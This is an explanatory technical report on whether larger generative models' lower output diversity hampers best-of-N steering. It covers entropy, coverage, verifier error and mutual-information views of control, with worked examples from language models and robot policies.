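# Does lower output diversity in larger generative models make them harder to steer by sampling?

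## Steering by sampling and the measures of output diversity

A generative model produces text, images or robot movements by drawing at random from a probability distribution learned from data, so the same request can give different results. A simple way to steer the model without retraining it is to draw several outputs, score them and keep the best. This is commonly called best-of-N, where N is the number of draws. The scorer, which can be a second model, a test program or a person, is called the verifier. Best-of-N works only if the draws differ in ways that matter for the goal. Some studies find that larger language and image models give less varied outputs than smaller ones, which may make them harder to steer by sampling.

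If a program asks a model for ten candidate actions and gets ten that are nearly the same, even a perfect verifier won't help, because it has no real alternatives to choose from. *LiTS* (Li and Tao, 2026) reports a similar case, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, proposed moves to a program that searched for crossword solutions. The program called the model 127 times on 16 different puzzle states, and 81.1% of the proposals were duplicates, even though the program raised the randomness setting from 0.8 to 1.2 whenever it detected one. The search still failed when Li and Tao scored the moves using the true answers. This is one game and one rather old model, but it shows that a search can fail even when its scoring is correct.

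A milder version of this problem appears in robots. In *PlanDiv*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied a vision-language-action model, which is a robot policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. In simulation, a single candidate action succeeded from 76% of the starting states. When they drew eight candidates with the policy's internal plan held fixed, at least one succeeded from 86%. A verifier choosing among the eight could therefore have raised the success rate by at most ten percentage points, because none of the candidates succeeded in the other 14% of states. The returns from extra candidates shrank at nearly the same rate in two policies that had no such plan, which suggests that holding the plan fixed was not the main cause.

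### How a model turns randomness into outputs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampler draws one token, the token joins the text, and the next step begins. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, write the probability of a complete output $y_{1:N}$, given a prompt $x$, as the product of its steps:

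$$P(y_{1:N}\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{1:t-1})$$

A prompt determines a distribution over whole answers, but nobody can write that distribution out because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

Temperature is a number $T$ that divides the scores before the model converts them. In terms of the original probabilities $p_i$, the new ones are

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

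At $T=1$ the distribution is unchanged. Below 1, likely tokens become more likely, and as $T$ approaches 0 the sampler always picks the most likely token. Above 1, the distribution flattens. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, and it acts on individual tokens, whereas the user cares about whole answers or actions. Li and Tao attribute their duplicates to this. In their account, two calls with the same prompt tend to produce actions with the same meaning, even at high temperature, because the extra randomness goes into the choice of tokens.

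Most language models in use are trained in two phases. In the first, the model learns only to predict its data, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks reward, which turns it into an assistant or an agent. Roughly speaking, a base model continues a question in the many ways the writers of its data might have, while a post-trained model gives the kind of answer that was rewarded. Yang and colleagues compared Llama models before and after post-training and found that the effective number of next tokens had typically dropped by a factor of two to five. This complicates any claim about size, because a researcher who compares a small assistant with a large one may well be comparing two different courses of post-training too.

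Diffusion models, which are used in image generators and many robot policies, instead start from latent noise, a vector of random numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. At each step, a neural network predicts the noise in the current vector and the sampler removes part of it, until what remains is an image or, for a robot, a short sequence of movements. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (2026) describes this procedure for robots and a close relative, flow matching, in which the network learns a velocity for every point and the sampler follows these velocities from noise to action.

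Some samplers add fresh noise during generation. With a deterministic sampler, which *OGPO* (2026) treats as the typical case for noise steering, all the randomness comes from the starting noise vector, so the same noise in the same scene gives the same action. The model's output diversity then depends on how much the output changes when the starting noise changes.

A model's output may hardly vary from one sample to the next. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) drew four actions per decision from a robot policy named Cosmos Policy and divided the variance among the four by the overall variance of actions. The ratio stayed below 0.005 with both one and five denoising steps, each tried with and without an option that scales the variance. A low ratio is partly to be expected, since a robot has to do very different things at different moments but roughly one thing at any given moment. The paper does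 not claim that more variance among the samples would have improved control.

### Three ways to steer

A control signal is anything a user or program varies to change the output. Steerability is how close a given kind of control signal can bring the output to a chosen goal, so a model can be easy to steer with one kind and hard to steer with another. The main options are choosing among samples, changing the prompt, and changing the model's latent noise or activations. These depend on output diversity to very different degrees.

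Choosing among samples changes neither the prompt nor the model, so it works only if the same prompt produces varied outputs. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a single-task diffusion policy becomes almost deterministic and best-of-N collapses to best-of-1. The researchers avoided this by stopping training early, which kept the policy random but may have made it worse. Their multi-task policies did not have the problem.

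Changing the prompt shifts the whole distribution of outputs. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly outputs "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city in the world. Resampling that prompt doesn't help a user who wants a different city. But a user who wants a city in Kenya can ask for one, and it does no harm if the answer is Nairobi every time. Steering by prompt requires outputs that follow the prompt, which a model can produce even if it has only one answer per prompt. It also requires the user to know what to ask for.

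A program can also choose the latent noise instead of sampling it at random. According to *Action-to-Action Flow Matching* (2026), this technique is familiar in image and video synthesis but still rare in robotics. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, applies it to robots by keeping a diffusion policy frozen and using reinforcement learning to train a second policy, which chooses the noise vector that the first turns into an action.

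Steering by choosing the noise vector requires some variety at a fixed prompt, because if the output doesn't depend on the noise, there is nothing to choose between. But the wanted output need not be common. If one noise vector in a million leads to it, ten random draws will almost certainly miss it, while a search that uses failed attempts to choose the next vector may still find it.

An activation edit adds to or overwrites a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it computes. This shifts the output distribution itself, much as a new prompt does, so how spread out the distribution was beforehand matters little. Near-identical outputs at a fixed prompt therefore make best-of-N less effective, but leave open whether prompts and activation edits can steer the model.

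### Entropy, effective number, coverage and distinct outputs

The standard measure of spread is Shannon entropy. If the possible outputs have probabilities $p_i$, then

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

in bits. The term $-\log_2 p_i$ is the surprise of output $i$ (one bit for the result of a fair coin toss), and $H$ is the average surprise of a draw. It is zero when one output is certain.

Entropy in bits is hard to picture, so many authors convert it into an effective number of outputs, $2^H$. Yang and colleagues explain this as the number of sides on a fair die with the same uncertainty, and their own measure adjusts this number for the length of the text to give an effective number of choices per token. For images, *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the entropy by its maximum, giving a score from 0 to 1.

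Unlike the previous two quantities, coverage is defined relative to a goal. It is the total probability $c$ that a model gives to outputs that satisfy the goal. If best-of-N makes $N$ independent draws, the chance that it has at least one suitable output to choose from is $1-(1-c)^N$.

One can also count the different outputs that turn up in $k$ draws. An output with probability $p_i$ fails to appear in any of them with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, so the expected count is

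$$\sum_i\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

A robot policy might reach for a cup in four ways, with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. For simplicity, we treat each way as a single choice to which temperature applies directly.

| Temperature | First behaviour | Each of the others | Entropy (bits) | Effective number | Expected distinct in ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
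| 2 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 1.15 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

At temperature 1 the policy can produce four behaviours, but ten sampled candidates will contain, on average, little more than one distinct behaviour. This is called mode concentration, which means that probability is concentrated on one or a few typical outputs. Authors who consider it a fault call it mode collapse.

Low diversity is a problem here only if something blocks the usual approach to the cup, though the entropy is 0.24 bits either way. If the usual approach is blocked and only the fourth behaviour works, coverage is 0.01. Ten draws then have a 9.6% chance of including that behaviour, and it takes 69 draws to reach even odds. If the usual approach works, coverage is 0.97 and a single draw is nearly always enough.

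Doubling the temperature looks very worthwhile. It replaces each probability with its square root, so 0.97 becomes about 0.985 and 0.01 becomes 0.1, and dividing by the total across all four behaviours, 1.285, gives the second row of the table. The chance that ten draws contain the fourth behaviour rises from 9.6% to about 56%, while the usual approach still accounts for about three draws in four.

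### Variety of wording and variety that matters

The example assumed a definition of one behaviour, but with text, choosing that definition is most of the difficulty. Suppose the four behaviours are four pieces of advice, and the model can word each in a hundred equally likely ways. The entropy over strings of text is then $\log_2 100$ bits higher than the entropy over pieces of advice, at 6.9 bits, and the effective number of strings is 118. Ten draws give 9.6 different strings on average, but still only 1.3 different pieces of advice.

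A measure of diversity relevant to steering must therefore group equivalent outputs before counting them. *NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. For programs that operate a computer through its screen, *Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) compares actions by their effects. For example, click(300, 450) and click(300, 452) land on the same download button, so its search keeps only one. Tang, Chen and Lan warn that without such a rule, the tree of explored actions grows but the range of situations it reaches does not.

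Lexical variety can rise during post-training while variety of meaning falls, so measuring only the words can be misleading. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled from the seven-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open language models, at successive stages of training. They measured lexical variety by counting distinct word sequences relative to the number expected by chance. To measure variety of meaning, they converted each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and took the average distance between embeddings. On a story-writing task, the version trained to reason step by step scored higher than the base model on lexical variety (0.80 against 0.23) but lower on variety of meaning (0.20 against 0.54).

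For robots, output diversity is variation in numerical actions rather than in words. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) separately measures the average distance between eight candidate actions and whether their outcomes differ consistently. To measure consistency, the researchers executed every candidate twice and looked for states in which one candidate succeeded both times while another failed both times. They found 20 such states. Shuffling the candidates' labels between the two runs produced about 15 by chance, so it seems a verifier would have had a real choice in only a few of them. The data cover only four tasks and three episodes, and the researchers call their significance tests exploratory.

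### Why entropy alone misleads

All four behaviours in the example were valid, but real distributions also have a tail of errors, and the trade-off that temperature seemed to offer depends on leaving that tail out. With the tail included, the first behaviour might have a probability of 0.96 and the three alternatives 0.01 each, with a thousand kinds of nonsense sharing the last 0.01. At temperature 2, the nonsense takes 71% of the probability, while each alternative rises only from 1% to a little over 2%. Entropy rises from 0.42 to 8.3 bits, or from 1.3 effective outputs to more than 300, nearly all of them nonsense.

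Real token distributions have this shape, according to Banayeeanzade and colleagues: very sharp at the front, then a long tail in which valid and invalid tokens mix. They therefore separate two quantities. If $V$ is the set of valid outputs,

$$\mathrm{Val}(p)=\sum_{y\in V}p(y),\qquad \mathrm{Div}(p)=\frac{e^{H(\tilde p)}}{|V|}$$

where $\tilde p$ is the distribution over valid outputs only, rescaled to sum to one, and $H$ is in natural units, hence the $e$ in place of the 2. Validity is coverage for the very broad goal of giving some acceptable answer. Diversity is the effective number of valid outputs as a share of all the valid outputs there are, which assumes that each of them is equally welcome. In the example with the thousand kinds of nonsense, doubling the temperature raises diversity from 0.30 to 0.56 and cuts validity from 0.99 to 0.29. A good verifier could still make use of such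 a sample, since it can throw the nonsense away, but most of the draws go to waste.

The same arithmetic works in reverse, which matters more when comparing models. Suppose one model gives two valid behaviours a probability of 0.25 each and spreads the other half evenly over eight different mistakes. Its entropy is 3 bits, or eight effective outputs. A second model makes no mistakes and gives each valid behaviour 0.5, so its entropy is 1 bit, or two effective outputs. By the plain measure, the second model is a quarter as diverse as the first. Yet it is the better one to sample from, because ten draws from it contain both valid behaviours 99.8% of the time, against 89% for the first.

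Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, press this point about reinforcement learning for mathematics, where a checker can tell right solutions from wrong ones. Wrong solutions vastly outnumber right ones, so a training method that rewards entropy as such tends to reward a wide assortment of mistakes. They propose an effective entropy that leaves the mistakes out:

$$H_{\text{eff}}=-\sum_y r(y)\,p(y)\log p(y)$$

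where $r(y)$ is 1 for a valid output and 0 for any other. For the two models just described it comes to 1 bit each, which seems right, as both offer the same two behaviours. The agreement is partly luck, though. The quantity mixes how much probability the valid outputs receive with how evenly they share it, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that gave one right answer with certainty would score zero. For long mathematical solutions, each with a minute probability, this hardly matters. For a choice among four robot movements it would.

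There is no general answer to how much entropy a model should have. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) notes that text with too much entropy reads as incoherent and text with too little reads as repetitive. It proposes that a model is well calibrated when the entropy of the text it generates equals its average surprisal on real text. This is a sensible standard for imitating text, but a model can meet it and still be unlikely to produce the outputs a particular user needs.

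Part of a measured loss of diversity may come from the model making fewer errors, and the size of that part has to be checked for each task. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt and measured how much they varied in meaning, first across all the outputs and then across only the correct ones. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, less than 10% of the drop between the base and post-trained models remained among correct programs. That figure may be too low, because a separate comparison of program structure suggests that the correct programs had become more alike in ways the first measure missed. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about the form of its answer, 83% of the drop remained among correct answers.

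## The case that lower diversity weakens steering

Best-of-N can only return an output that the model has sampled. A model's probabilities add up to one, so any probability that training adds to typical outputs has to come from the others. If a user or a control program needs an output that lost probability, it will turn up less often, and if its probability falls far enough, no practical number of samples is likely to include it. If larger models concentrate their outputs more, as some studies find, then on this argument they should be harder to steer towards unusual outputs by sampling.

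In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, argues that the loss of variety he calls mode collapse makes sampling less useful for finding a correct answer. He attributes this loss to post-training rather than model size. Raising the temperature would normally produce more varied completions to search through. In a collapsed model, he writes, the distribution is the same at every temperature, which makes the setting useless and best-of-N less effective. He thinks developers accept this because post-training improves the default answer, which every user sees, while the loss of variety only becomes visible when someone compares many outputs.

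The claim about temperature can only be approximately true. Branwen attributes the effect to "flattened logits" (logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities), but his description better fits a very wide gap between the top score and the rest, since equal scores would make every token equally likely. If an output is $r$ times less likely than the typical one, a temperature of $T$ makes it $r^{1/T}$ times less likely. At a temperature of 2, an output that was a hundred times rarer becomes ten times rarer, which is why doubling the temperature helped so much with the robot reaching for a cup. An output that was a million times rarer is still a thousand times rarer, and ten draws will include it about 1% of the time. Raising the temperature further would make it more common, but would also make unlikely errors more common. Branwen therefore seems roughly right about severe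 collapse and too pessimistic about mild cases, and he gives no measurements of which is more common.

### The odds of drawing a wanted output

If the wanted behaviour has coverage $c$, each draw misses it with probability $1-c$, so the chance of at least one hit in $N$ independent draws is $1-(1-c)^N$. With coverage of 0.05, a sample of 32 contains a hit about 81% of the time. With coverage of 0.002, the figure is about 6%. Solving for $N$ gives the number of draws needed for a chosen chance of success $q$:

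$$N=\frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-c)}$$

A 95% chance of drawing at least one output that the verifier accepts takes 59 draws at coverage 0.05 and 1,497 at coverage 0.002, or roughly three divided by the coverage. If a program instead keeps drawing until the verifier accepts an output, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the average number of draws as $1/c$, where $c$ is the coverage. That is 20 draws at the higher coverage and 500 at the lower.

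The number of draws needed therefore rises in proportion as coverage falls, so a model that is 25 times less likely to produce the wanted behaviour needs about 25 times as many. Whether this matters depends on how much time and compute each draw takes. Someone who wants one good proof might accept 1,500 attempts, but a robot that must move within a fraction of a second can't wait for them.

Averages over many prompts can hide part of the problem. If every prompt has coverage of 0.05, 32 draws succeed on 81% of prompts. If half the prompts have coverage of 0.098 and the other half 0.002, the average is still 0.05, but 32 draws succeed on only 51%. The success rate rises from 81% to 96% on the first half but falls to 6% on the second. A model could therefore keep its average single-draw score and become much worse under best-of-N.

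### How far selection can shift a model

One can also treat best-of-N as a new model with its own distribution over outputs. The usual measure of how far this distribution is from the original is the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, averaged over the outputs of the new distribution.

The calculation is short if every single output is very improbable and no two of them tie. Rank the possible outputs by the verifier's score, and let $u$ be the share of the model's probability that lies below a given output. For one ordinary draw, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The largest of $N$ such values has density $Nu^{N-1}$, which gives

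$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\!\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

At $N=32$ the result is about 2.5 nats, where a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit. Since $e^{2.5}$ is about 12, the outputs that best-of-32 returns are typically about 12 times likelier under best-of-32 than in a single sample. Each doubling of $N$ adds less than 0.7 nats, so the effect of selection grows slowly compared with the number of samples.

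Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and it can be loose when a model has few distinct outputs. Their simplest example has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. With enough draws, best-of-N nearly always returns the good one, which makes it twice as likely as before and shifts the distribution by $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. More draws can't shift it further, although the formula's value keeps growing. Low diversity also limits the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected output beats a fresh draw, counting ties as half. The win rate is at most $N/(N+1)$ in general, or 97% for 32 draws, but it never exceeds 75% in the two-output model, because even the good output ties with half of the fresh draws.

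For a distribution $p$, Beirami and colleagues bound the gap between the formula and the true shift by

$$2N(N-1)\sum_y p(y)^2$$

The sum is the probability that two independent draws are identical. If repeats are very rare, the formula is nearly exact, but if they are common, best-of-N may fall well short of it. The robot in the earlier example reached for the cup in its usual way 97% of the time. If only the fourth way works, best-of-10 shifts its distribution by 0.13 nats, compared with the formula's upper bound of 1.4. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the upper bound to continuous outputs, so it also applies to diffusion models.

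The bound shows when a goal is out of reach. A model that always delivers the wanted behaviour must differ from the original by at least $\log(1/c)$, which is 3.0 nats at coverage 0.05 and 6.2 nats at coverage 0.002. Best-of-32 can shift the model by at most 2.5 nats, so it can't fully achieve either goal. A shift of 6.2 nats requires at least about 1,300 draws. Beirami and colleagues, however, want the reward to rise with as little drift as possible, because a model that stays close to the original is likely to keep its other abilities. Limited reach is a drawback only when the goal is far from what the model usually does.

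### When the verifier makes mistakes

With a perfect verifier, low coverage just means paying for more draws. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied what happens when the verifier is a reward model, a network trained to predict how good an answer is, and sometimes gets it wrong. They describe the goal by a comparator $\pi^\star$, an imagined model that behaves as the user would like, and compare it with the model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from which the samples actually come. For a prompt $x$, their coverage coefficient is

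$$\mathcal{C}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\star(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The ratio measures how many times more often the comparator gives an output than the real model does, and the coefficient averages this over the comparator's outputs. It equals 1 if the two models are the same, and it becomes large if the comparator often gives outputs that the real model rarely gives. High coverage thus means a low coefficient. If the comparator is the real model restricted to suitable outputs, the ratio is $1/c$ for all of them, so coverage of 0.05 gives a coefficient of 20 and coverage of 0.002 gives a coefficient of 500.

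Let $\varepsilon$ be the verifier's typical error on the model's ordinary outputs (the root of the mean squared error). Huang and colleagues prove that no method of selection can guarantee a shortfall in reward, compared with the comparator, below

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{\mathcal{C}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

This holds no matter how many samples the method uses. For any method, some combination of true reward and flawed verifier makes it do at least this badly. With the same verifier error, raising the coefficient from 20 to 500 makes this lower bound five times as high.

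For best-of-N in particular, they prove an upper limit. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most about

$$\frac{\mathcal{C}}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term falls as $N$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an output as good as the comparator's. The second term rises, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an output that the verifier badly overrates. The best $N$ balances these two effects. When coverage drops by a factor of 25, the best $N$ rises about 8.5-fold and the guaranteed shortfall at that $N$ rises about 2.9-fold. The case against concentrated models is therefore stronger than it is under the hit formula alone. A program must draw more outputs when coverage is low, which exposes it to more of the verifier's mistakes.

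Suppose one draw in a thousand is a wrong output that the verifier ranks above every right one. Best-of-N then succeeds only if the sample contains at least one right output and none of these wrong ones. If each draw has probability $c$ of being right, this happens with probability $0.999^N-(0.999-c)^N$.

| Draws | Success at coverage 0.05 | Success at coverage 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 78% | 6% |
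| 77 | 91% | 13% |
| 549 | 58% | 39% |
| 1,497 | 22% | 21% |

The best number of draws is 77 at coverage 0.05 and 549 at coverage 0.002. Even with the ideal $N$, the success rate at the lower coverage is at most 39%. The 1,497 draws that gave a 95% chance of containing a right output now lead to a right choice only about a fifth of the time. In practice nobody knows the ideal $N$ for each prompt, as Huang and colleagues point out, so a program that keeps adding draws may exceed it.

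Their experiments show the same decline with real verifiers. They generated 20,000 answers per prompt and used subsamples to simulate best-of-N, with reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters as verifiers. For Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft language model, best-of-8,192 with the smallest verifier lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 5.6% relative to an ordinary draw, while the largest verifier raised it by 13.1%. Huang and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule, which accepts each answer with a probability based on its score and limits how strongly any one answer is favoured. With the smallest verifier, this rule turned the loss into a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error. With better verifiers, it mostly made little difference. These experiments vary the verifier and the selection rule, not coverage, so the evidence linking coverage to the decline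 comes from the proofs.

### Steering measured as distance from a goal

So far we have treated an output as either right or wrong, but many goals are matters of degree. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked language models to rewrite texts and measured how close the results came to a target. They used fixed formulas to score every text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1. Each text and each request is then a point in a four-dimensional space, and the steering error is the straight-line distance between the request and the model's text.

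They split the steering error into miscalibration and side effects. Miscalibration is how far the model overshoots or undershoots in the requested direction, as a share of the requested change. Side effects are changes at right angles to that direction, as a share of the total change the model made. For example, a user might want a text's reading difficulty raised from 0.4 to 0.7 with its formality left at 0.4. If the model raises difficulty to 0.6 and formality to 0.7, the steering error is 0.32, miscalibration is 0.33 and the side-effect score is 0.83. The side-effect score is high because the model changed formality, which the user wanted left alone, more than it changed difficulty.

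The main test paired 64 source texts with 32 goals each, for 2,048 requests. Each request named three of the four attributes and used "slightly" or "much" to indicate the amount of change. Median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.77 when target levels were picked at random. Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 to 0.455 between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1. But size made little difference to side effects, and Chang and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in steering error from larger or newer models.

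Side effects followed the correlations found in ordinary writing. Difficult texts tend to be formal, and models asked only to make a text more difficult also made it more formal. Llama 3.3's median error was 0.404 when it had to change difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it had to change them in opposite directions. This fits the argument about typical outputs quite well, since a user who wants an unusual combination gets something closer to the usual one.

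Chang and colleagues then tried two remedies on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The first was more elaborate prompting, such as giving specific editing instructions, asking the model to propose edits before rewriting, or telling it to change nothing else. The best prompt reduced miscalibration to 0.444, but side effects stayed severe with every prompt. The second remedy, best-of-N sampling, helped more. With only four draws, the model's steering error fell to 0.404, lower than any larger model or any prompt achieved with a single draw. Its median side-effect score was 0.673, compared with 0.718 for the best single-draw model.

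They conclude that the model can produce the desired rewrites but seldom does, which this report calls low coverage. But drawing more samples helped little. They drew up to 128, and doubling the number of samples never lowered the median error by more than 0.031. Five doublings therefore can't have reduced the error from 0.404 to below about 0.25.

The sampling results are also about as favourable as they could be, because the program that picked the best rewrite used the same formulas as the final measurement and so made no mistakes. No user can count on such a verifier. Chang and colleagues also didn't measure the models' diversity or run best-of-N on the larger ones. Their results show that, at least for this task, sampling alternatives can fix errors that better prompts don't, but not that a less varied model would have gained less from it.

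### Low coverage and low entropy

Each step of the argument depends on the coverage of the wanted behaviour, and entropy matters only through its effect on that coverage. For example, when Beirami and colleagues asked Google's Gemma model "What is the capital of France?", the usual formula greatly overstated how far best-of-N could shift the answer. Selection can barely change the answer to that prompt, but no change is needed because the typical answer is correct.

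Chang and colleagues provide a less trivial case. They used reinforcement learning to train the small Llama model on only two goals, reading difficulty and formality, rewarding rewrites that landed near the target. Before training, the average steering error was 0.300 for a single draw and 0.210 for the best of 128. After training, a single draw averaged 0.119, lower than the original model's best of 128. Training had moved probability onto rewrites that the original model rarely produced. Side effects didn't improve (the average score went from 0.147 to 0.160), so the gain came from better calibration. Chang and colleagues don't report whether the trained model's outputs were less varied, but for these goals it would hardly have mattered.

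Entropy is also an average, and averages can miss the outputs on which best-of-N depends. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this point about a different average, the KL divergence between a model and the data it learns from. They define a coverage profile,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the target distribution, $\hat\pi$ is the trained model, and the probability also averages over prompts. In words, it is the share of target outputs that the model makes at least $N$ times rarer than the target does. They prove that best-of-N succeeds if and only if this share is small. When they trained models on a reasoning task involving graphs, the KL divergence improved steadily throughout, but the coverage profile sometimes got worse. For large $N$, the profile was also the better predictor of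 whether a sample would contain a correct answer. A falling average loss can therefore go together with a weaker best-of-N.

The argument is strongest when one prompt has to serve several goals. Suppose nine users in ten want output A, the tenth wants output B, and their prompts are identical. A model that can answer only once should always give A, which satisfies 90% of users. Giving A and B in proportion to demand would satisfy only 82%. With eight draws and a verifier that recognises what each user wants, always giving A still satisfies 90%, but the proportional model satisfies 96%. The best possible split, 58% A and 42% B, satisfies 99.8%. Training a model to give the best single answer can therefore make it worse for best-of-N. The example depends on the prompts being identical, so it doesn't apply if the tenth user can ask for B.

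## The case that concentrated outputs can be easier to steer

If users can say which output they want, a model that always gives A when asked for A and B when asked for B satisfies everyone with a single draw, even though its outputs don't vary for either prompt.

A user who states a goal usually wants outputs that meet it, so variation away from the goal is error. If someone tells a robot to pick up the red cup, a policy that does so every time is easier to control than one that sometimes picks up the blue cup. Consistency also makes it easier to learn how a model responds. If a prompt gives nearly the same image every time, a user can change one word and see its effect. If images vary a lot under the same prompt, the user has to generate several with each wording to find out what the change did. Low diversity at a fixed prompt can therefore be a sign that the prompt determines the output.

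### Control as mutual information

Information theory offers a way to make this precise. Let $U$ be the control signal, such as an instruction, and $Y$ the model's behaviour. The mutual information between them is

$$I(U;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid U)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the behaviour across all users' instructions, and $H(Y\mid U)$ is the entropy that remains when the instruction is fixed, averaged over instructions. The difference is the number of bits the instruction provides about the behaviour. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd use this quantity, for a given starting state, to measure how much a controller controls a system. They call the remaining entropy the control loss, because the controller doesn't govern that variation.

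Suppose there are four equally likely instructions and four behaviours, one for each instruction. Three models might respond as follows.

| Model | Entropy across instructions (bits) | Entropy at a fixed instruction (bits) | Control (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows each instruction exactly | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ignores instructions and varies at random | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Always does the same thing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

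A model that follows instructions perfectly and a model that does the same thing whatever the prompt both have zero entropy at a fixed prompt, even though only the first can be controlled. A researcher can't tell them apart by resampling single prompts, and has to change the prompt and check whether the behaviour changes with it.

Touchette and Lloyd define control as perfect when every final state is reachable and each has at least one control setting that leads to it with certainty. The random model doesn't meet this definition because it can reach all four behaviours but none reliably. The constant model doesn't meet it either, since it is perfectly reliable but can produce only one behaviour.

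Concentrating a model's outputs can therefore increase control or destroy it. We can compare two more models with the same four instructions. The first is noisy, and does what the user asked 70% of the time and each of the other three behaviours 10% of the time. The second has a default behaviour, which it always produces when the user asks for it. When the user asks for any other behaviour, it produces the default 60% of the time and the requested behaviour 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature, which we again apply directly to whole behaviours, concentrates the outputs of both models.

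| Temperature | Noisy model: entropy at a fixed instruction | Noisy model: control | Default model: entropy at a fixed instruction | Default model: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.59 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Near 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the two models offer almost the same amount of control. As the temperature falls, the noisy model approaches perfect control, while the default model loses what control it had. Concentration helps if the most likely output under each instruction is the one the user wants, and it hurts if the most likely output is the same for every instruction. Much of the disagreement about whether low diversity helps or hurts steering seems to be about which case is more typical of real models.

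The rewriting test by Chang and colleagues suggests that real models can be somewhere in between. In the main comparison, the models always chose the most likely token, so outputs at a fixed prompt had no deliberate randomness, but the rewrites missed their targets by a wide margin. Unlike the constant model, however, these models did respond to requests.

### What mutual information leaves out

Mutual information depends on how often users give each instruction. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 possible actions, 99 of which lead to one outcome and the last to another. Choosing uniformly among the actions gives only about 0.05 nats of mutual information, but splitting the choices evenly between the two outcomes gives 0.69 nats, or one bit. The paper therefore uses channel capacity, the highest mutual information that any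 distribution of actions can achieve. *Empowerment* (2013) also defines an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to what it later senses. For a generative model, the equivalent of the last action would be a prompt that few people think of but that reliably produces something different. A test with ordinary prompts would measure almost no control, even though a user who knew the unusual prompt could use it to change the output.

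A more serious problem is that mutual information doesn't depend on whether the user gets the right behaviour. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with two goals and an interface that delivers the chosen one 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time it fails without revealing the goal, so the mutual information between goal and outcome is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the interface so that choosing either goal delivers the other, the mutual information is still 0.9 bits, but the user never gets what they want.

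In defence of the measure, a user can often learn to work around a consistent mistake. Someone who notices that two buttons are swapped can press the other one, but this doesn't help if the buttons work at random. Learning to work around mistakes gets harder as the number of possible instructions grows, and a user with only one attempt has no chance to learn. A test of steerability therefore has to measure both how close the output comes to the goal and how much it depends on the instruction.

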